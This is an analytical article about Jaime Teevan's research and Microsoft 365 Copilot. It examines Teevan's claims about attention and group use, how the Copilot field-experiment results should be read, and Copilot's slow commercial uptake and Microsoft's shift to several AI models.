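Teevan also linked her attention research to Copilot. On WorkLab she said that people can get things done without a clear hour to concentrate. Meetings, emails and, in her case, four children interrupt work. People cope with this well, she said, but they need help moving their attention from one thing to the next. She said she had done a lot of work on how AI could give that help, and "that is at the core of Copilot."

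Some of the ways Teevan uses Copilot fit that description. When she joins a meeting late, she asks Copilot what she missed. Even when she has been there the whole time, she sometimes asks whether a question has already been answered. When she described her morning list of five things, Wood said that it let a person "be micro productive", and Teevan agreed. But it is easy to find old ideas in a finished product, and she named no study or design decision that would connect those ideas to Copilot.

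Copilot also departs from microproductivity in one important way. Teevan's earlier tools split a piece of writing into parts that people could do in spare moments, whereas Copilot often writes the whole draft and leaves the person to judge it. Judging a long draft may need the sustained concentration that the earlier tools were meant to make unnecessary.

### Summaries and columns of text

Teevan told WorkLab that, according to research on summarization, a summary on its own is "almost never that useful". Two people can agree on everything that happened in a meeting and still need different things from it, such as a list of tasks or ideas to think about. They need a summary tailored to them, or a way to ask further questions about the meeting.

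Teevan had said something different a moment earlier, when she praised summaries for showing people the structure of a meeting they had attended. Perhaps she meant that a plain summary is useful at first but not enough. She did not name the research, but her early work is consistent with her point. The 2005 search paper cites an earlier study in which people disagreed about which results were relevant even when they had described their aims in almost the same words. Copilot users can ask questions about a meeting as well as read a summary of it. The link between this feature and the research is again only Teevan's suggestion.

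The other finding surprised Teevan. Microsoft had worked hard to make Copilot handle numbers in Excel, and then saw people filling columns with text, such as survey responses, and asking Copilot to make sense of them. Someone who once had to read every response could now ask for the main themes. She imagined what she called "collective intelligence", in which a company would ask all its employees for their priorities and then ask Copilot for the priorities of the whole organization.

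In this case the researchers learned from the product. The example is also the best support for Teevan's argument about known needs, because few people planning an AI feature for a spreadsheet would have started with prose. She did not say how many people used Copilot this way, or whether the themes it found were right.

### What a shipped product can measure

Microsoft can see what people type into Excel more easily than it can find out how Copilot affects them. On *Ideas*, Hofman said researchers can measure effects on people "somewhat well" in a laboratory or a narrowly targeted field experiment, but doing so in products a large company ships at scale is much harder. He expects the solution to combine automatic usage data with surveys, and technical methods with social ones, in a form that an organization busy shipping products can use.

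Personalized search had been easier to evaluate from usage data. If people click on a result that Bing has moved to the top, that is decent evidence that they wanted it. But usage data can't distinguish someone who kept a paragraph written by Copilot because they found it excellent from someone who kept it without reading it closely.

Butler gave an example of how such data can mislead. In one study, software engineers were given AI tools and told they would now be very productive. They did not know how to get more out of the tools, but their managers expected results, so they worked harder using their existing methods. Their output rose, and anyone who looked only at output would have credited the tools.

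Hofman compared the present with the early years of social media, when companies optimized for adoption and engagement because those seemed the obvious goals. He said it is hard, decades later, to work out what happened and why. He does not want AI companies to repeat this by looking only at adoption and speed.

Teevan asked what leaders could do. Hofman answered that they should make effects on people an explicit part of product design, because employees are unlikely to do so on their own initiative when they have "so much pressure to just build things and get them out there". As chief scientist, Teevan is one of the people who could act on that. She agreed that short-term thinking was a problem, then turned the conversation to AI literacy, a remedy that depends more on users than on the teams that build the products.

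## Where Teevan wants Copilot to go, and what its use has shown

Teevan has also argued that computers should start asking people questions, to take some of the burden of writing prompts off users. In *Microsoft's chief scientist*, a June article for Fortune, Teevan (2024) admitted that Microsoft seemed to have created a new problem. Millions of people had turned to AI to get past the blank page, but after a year of language models in Office they faced an empty prompt box instead. They had to phrase requests in unintuitive ways, and a phrasing that worked one day might fail once the model changed.

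### Questions from the computer

Some of these questions would clarify a request. A colleague asked to turn a document into slides would first ask who the audience was and how much detail to include, and Teevan thinks AI should do the same. Other questions would challenge the user. While writing the article, she asked a model which counterpoints she had missed, and it replied with a question about how AI's limitations might affect the quality of its questions. She concluded that people must be willing to challenge the AI in return.

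She also wanted AI to improve conversations between people, and gave an example from the making of Copilot. Early on, Microsoft had very limited access to the new model, so she set up a daily call with people from Word, Outlook, Teams and other products. She shared her screen, and together they tried increasingly creative prompts. She called the sessions "just a hack to make progress", but each team learned from what the others asked. This is her most specific account of her work in those months, though she is the only source for it.

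In most of her examples, Teevan prompts first, asking the model to challenge her. She also tells readers to try suggested prompts in Teams, such as "What questions are unresolved?" This helps people who already know they want a challenge. An assistant that raised questions without being asked would help more people, but it would annoy anyone who only wanted a quick summary.

### From one user to a group

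By November 2024 Teevan was more concerned with what people asked Copilot to do. She told Microsoft's podcast WorkLab that users are biased toward giving it easy, boring tasks and toward thinking only of their own work. She considers all work collaborative, even writing a document, and wanted Copilot to turn conversations into "durable artifacts" that a group could keep using. She said some customers were already holding meetings to produce such documents.

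*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case that Microsoft's researchers heard about. A customer's staff used to take turns writing their parts of a document. Now they meet to discuss the topic, and Copilot drafts the document from the transcript. Teevan may have had the same customer in mind, so the two accounts may be of a single example.

Wood, the WorkLab host, called a meeting that people can keep questioning afterwards "the infinite meeting". "Just what we all wanted, right?" Teevan replied.

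To explain what users were missing, Teevan compared AI to maps. People used paper maps for millennia. The first online maps, such as MapQuest, changed so little that people printed them. Phones with GPS gave turn-by-turn directions, which was useful but, to her, still not very creative. Once everyone was using digital maps, software could track the routes people were taking, predict traffic and reroute drivers. Ride-hailing apps came next, and Teevan said that with AI, "we still have the rideshare apps to discover."

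The comparison supports her case for group use better than her complaint about imagination. Traffic prediction needed large numbers of phones reporting their positions and companies that saw how to use the data, but it didn't need drivers to think of new uses for maps. If AI develops the same way, the missing ideas will have to come mainly from Microsoft and its competitors.

Teevan devoted a keynote to group use of AI. Its abstract, ESPC's *From One to Many*, calls for AI that supports "group goals, shared knowledge, and collective intelligence at scale". She also wants agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence, to coordinate work among people. On WorkLab she imagined one that would join a meeting, point out when the discussion was stuck and raise unanswered questions. She said AI in Planner, Microsoft's task-management program, could already break down a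 task and divide the work between people and software.

Her session for the HumanX conference was titled "The Future Isn't Autonomous, It's Agentic". That is hard to reconcile with WorkLab, where she defined agents as handling tasks autonomously. The abstract also includes the question of what happens when AI "doesn't just respond but leads". She may have meant that agents should work among people rather than replace them, but this isn't clear from the abstract.

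Microsoft's agents have so far mostly done work for individuals. On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) described Cowork, which completes multi-step tasks using a customer's work data, and Autopilots, long-running agents that include an "always-on personal agent". It did not mention coordinating a team in either description.

### Tool or collaborator

In April 2026, on the podcast *Ideas*, Teevan and colleagues discussed whether to think of AI as a tool or a collaborator. Jake Hofman favoured collaborator. He said researchers are used to interns who know a lot but make mistakes, and checking an AI's work feels similar. Jenna Butler had interviewed pairs of software developers who worked on the same team and code under the same manager, but differed in whether they used AI heavily. The heavy users were more likely to see it as a collaborator. When it failed, they assumed they had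 asked badly and tried again. Those who saw it as a tool looked only for the jobs they thought it was made for.

Butler's interviews can't show whether thinking of AI as a collaborator leads to success with it or results from that success. Rebecca Janssen, who studies the economics of AI at Microsoft, had more direct evidence. Her team trained one group to treat AI as a collaborator and taught another about its technical capabilities. The first group had a better experience and different results, though she did not say the results were better.

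Teevan agreed that the metaphor helps people stop expecting a computer to give the same correct answer every time. But she wondered whether a "slightly anthropomorphic metaphor limits our imagination". AI can very quickly combine what thousands of people have written, which no human colleague can do. When asked for a better metaphor, she said she didn't have one yet.

Her doubt applies to much of her own earlier proposals, because a colleague who asks for clarification, a critic and a meeting facilitator are all human roles. Her idea of "collective intelligence", in which Copilot draws a company's priorities from all its employees' replies, comes closer to something new.

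### What the field experiments measured

When Microsoft first sold Copilot, each company could buy at most 300 licences. Microsoft's researchers used this limit to run an experiment. Companies recruited at least two workers for every licence in the study, then assigned the licences at random. For six months the researchers compared workers who had licences with those who didn't, using data that Office programs record automatically, such as time spent in email. They could not see what anyone wrote.

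*Early Impacts*, which has four Microsoft authors, covers more than 6,000 workers at 56 companies. A Copilot licence cut the time people spent reading email by 12 minutes a week, or 7%. Those who used Copilot saved about half an hour a week. Meeting time did not change significantly.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, May 2025) is a fuller analysis of the experiment, covering 7,137 workers at 66 companies. Its four authors, including Christopher Stanton of Harvard Business School, thank Teevan's Office of Applied Research for help with the experiment. Teevan is not listed as an author. The main results are below, in hours. Regular users are those who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks.

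| Measure | Average before the trial | Effect of a licence | Effect on regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, per week | 11.65 | −1.29* | −3.56* |
| Working time in blocks free of email, per week | 26.18 | +1.44* | +3.96* |
| Teams meetings, per week | 5.22 | +0.08 | +0.19 |
| Time in Word, per week | 1.63 | +0.11 | +0.24 |
| Time to finish a document | 186.5 | −4.9 | −9.8 |
| Time to finish a document with coworkers' contributions | 287.9 | −41.6* | −72.8* |

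An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect. To estimate the last column, the researchers in essence used this formula:

effect on regular users = effect of a licence ÷ increase in the share of regular users

For email, the two published effects imply that about 36 in every 100 workers became regular users because they received a licence (1.29 ÷ 3.56 ≈ 0.36). The formula assumes that these people account for all the time saved. If occasional users also saved some time, 3.56 hours is too high. The figure of 1.29 hours does not depend on that assumption, so it is safer for an employer deciding whether to buy licences for everyone.

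Even 1.29 hours is more than six times the 12 minutes in the earlier paper, partly because that paper counted time spent reading messages, while the later one counted sessions in Outlook. A session continues as long as the person opens another email within 15 minutes, so somebody who glances at a message every ten minutes while writing a report would appear to be doing email all morning. Copilot users gathered their email into fewer blocks, which would reduce session time even if they read just as much. They may well have concentrated better as a result, but some of the 1.29 hours may not be time saved.

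The difference matters at Copilot's list price of $30 a month. Saving 12 minutes a week adds up to almost ten hours over 48 working weeks, so the employer pays about $38 per hour saved. If the saving is 1.29 hours a week, the employer pays about $6 per hour saved. Neither figure includes benefits outside email.

The larger analysis also weakened the finding in *Early Impacts* that Copilot users finished Word documents 12% faster. In *Shifting Work Patterns*, the time saving across all documents was about 5% for regular users, and the researchers could not rule out that there was no saving. The exception was documents to which coworkers had contributed, where the saving was 25%.

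Nadella said on the July 2026 call that NHS England, which runs the health service there, was giving Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and staff after a trial showed an average saving of 43 minutes a day. That is about three and a half hours in a five-day week, well above the average email saving in Microsoft's experiment, although the NHS figure may cover many other tasks. Nadella did not say how large the trial was or whether the staff had estimated the savings themselves.

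Surveys are a common way to judge such trials, but self-reports can be misleading because people may remember the draft that appeared in seconds and forget the time they spent correcting it. *Survey Insights on M365 Copilot Adoption* (2024), for example, asked participants what impact they felt Copilot had on various activities. Their answers show whether they like the product, but are weaker evidence of time saved than a comparison with colleagues who did not have it.

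### Whether groups gained

Janssen said on *Ideas* that gains for individuals "might not equal group productivity effects". The experiment's results fit her caution. Workers changed how they handled their own inboxes, but meetings, which a group has to change together, took as long as before, even though workers used Copilot more in Teams than in any other program.

Dillon and colleagues considered two explanations. They found more support for the idea that people couldn't change their meetings because few colleagues had Copilot. The other was that Copilot made meetings more efficient, which led people to use them for more kinds of work, so the total time stayed the same. If groups had started using meetings differently, the mix of meetings should have shifted, but it hardly did.

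They also compared workers who had more close coworkers with Copilot against those who had fewer, and found no significant differences. This was a weak test, because the typical participant had only one close coworker with a licence, and even in the half with more, an average of only 37% of close coworkers had one. The experiment is therefore little evidence of what happens when everyone on a team uses Copilot, which is the situation Teevan has in mind.

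Some results fit her view. The clearest saving on documents was on those with several contributors. At companies where more people used Copilot, users were also more likely to use it in Teams, which suggests it may be more valuable in Teams when colleagues have it too.

Averages also hid differences between companies. In *Early Impacts*, Dillon and colleagues found six companies where a licence significantly increased meeting time, by 26 minutes a week taken together, and others where it cut meetings by 25 minutes. Among 56 companies, some differences like these would arise by chance. Nobody can say which companies were better off without knowing what happened in the meetings.

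Teevan and Janssen both acknowledge that AI for groups is harder to build. Janssen said it needs a memory of the group, some sense of the emotional setting and a way to judge when to step in. Teevan said a group can work with AI in far more ways than one person can, and that models had already needed enormous scale to learn the simpler case.

### The commercial record

In October 2025, Microsoft still had not disclosed sales figures for Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). Microsoft reported 150 million monthly users, but that figure covered its whole "family of Copilots and agents", including products for programmers and security staff.

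In May, Kahn (2026) reported in *Microsoft lost its way in the AI race* that 20 million people had paid Copilot licences, less than 4.5% of Microsoft 365's 450 million customers. A quarter of the 20 million had joined since the start of the year. By the July earnings call, the total had passed 30 million.

The July count is the latest, since *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) pointed out that Microsoft gave no new user numbers in October. That month, *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) put Microsoft 365 at 470 million paid seats. Together the July and October figures give a share of between 6% and 7%, which is clearly higher than in May but still a small minority.

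Daily users also rose by nearly 50% in three months and more than fivefold in a year, according to Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), though Microsoft did not say how many there were. Volkswagen plans to give Copilot to more than 330,000 employees. Some of the growth in seats comes from E7, a package that combines Copilot with security software and tools for managing agents. EY, the accounting firm, bought E7 for 400,000 people. Companies that buy the package may want its other parts more than Copilot.

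### New management and other companies' models

In March 2026 Nadella merged the teams behind the consumer and business versions of Copilot. In *Microsoft’s Satya Nadella bet big on OpenAI and Copilot*, Oreskovic (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Microsoft had once offered more than a dozen Copilots, which confused customers. Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive, took charge of the combined product. Mustafa Suleyman, who had run the consumer version, moved to developing Microsoft's own models. Kahn names the five members of the new Copilot leadership team, and Teevan is not among them.

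Microsoft has also stopped relying on OpenAI alone. Copilot originally ran only on GPT models, but by early 2025 many businesses preferred Anthropic's Claude for complex work. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and it later used Claude to build Copilot Cowork. It now uses its own models too, and says one of them matches OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks at a much lower cost. By October 2026, 90% of Copilot queries went through an automatic mode that chooses a model for each task.

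Microsoft is betting that models will become interchangeable and that customers will pay for the data, security and software around them. This is close to Teevan's claim that context matters at least as much as the model. Yet Kahn reports that the option to use Claude in Copilot has been popular with businesses. They already had their own data in Copilot but evidently still cared which model processed it.

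### Why uptake was slow

Teevan says the use of AI has been limited because people have not been creative enough with it. She was talking about how people use Copilot, not about sales, but an employer has little reason to pay for a product that staff use only to tidy their email.

The field experiment suggests that employers matter at least as much as individual workers do. In the average week, 41% of the workers who had received licences used Copilot, but company averages ranged from 6.3% to 75%. The employer alone explained about 26% of the variation in use, compared with 12% for workers' earlier habits in email, meetings and Word. Dillon and colleagues suspect that the companies differed in training or management, which they could not measure. This still fits Teevan's view, because a good employer can show staff uses they would not have thought of. But it suggests that changing the workplace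 will achieve more than telling individuals to be more imaginative.

Her colleagues on *Ideas* gave social reasons. Butler said that people's willingness to use AI depends on how their managers and coworkers talk about it. Janssen mentioned research in which people saw AI users as lazy or less valuable. Butler described another study in which readers judged a woman less competent than a man when told that each had used AI to write the same text. Workers who expect such reactions have a reason to avoid Copilot or hide their use of it.

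Microsoft's executives have blamed some of their own decisions. Judson Althoff, who runs the commercial business, told Kahn that using one name for the consumer and business products was confusing. The company had also rewarded salespeople for promoting a basic version of the business product alongside the paid one, although only the paid one gave companies what they wanted. "We got that wrong," he said. Charles Lamanna, another member of the Copilot leadership team, came closer to Teevan's view when he said the hardest question had been "how do you help people change the way they work?"

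Investors were more worried about competition. In January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent that could operate Excel and PowerPoint by itself, while Microsoft was still selling an assistant. Karl Keirstead, an analyst at UBS, doubted that a company of Microsoft's size could change direction as fast as its new rivals. Tal Liani of Bank of America thought it might not have to, because customers will accept a good-enough product if it comes bundled with other products. Some customers also had to sort out who could open which files before they could safely turn on Copilot.

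Microsoft responds that the problem is easing. It says user satisfaction doubled over the nine months to July 2026 and has risen since, and that customers now reach high usage within days instead of months. In October, Nadella called selling AI to businesses "a decadelong thing". Within about a year, Microsoft had brought in Claude, launched Cowork, reorganized the Copilot teams and begun selling E7, so it is impossible to tell from its growth figures which of these changes persuaded customers, or whether people had just found better uses for Copilot.
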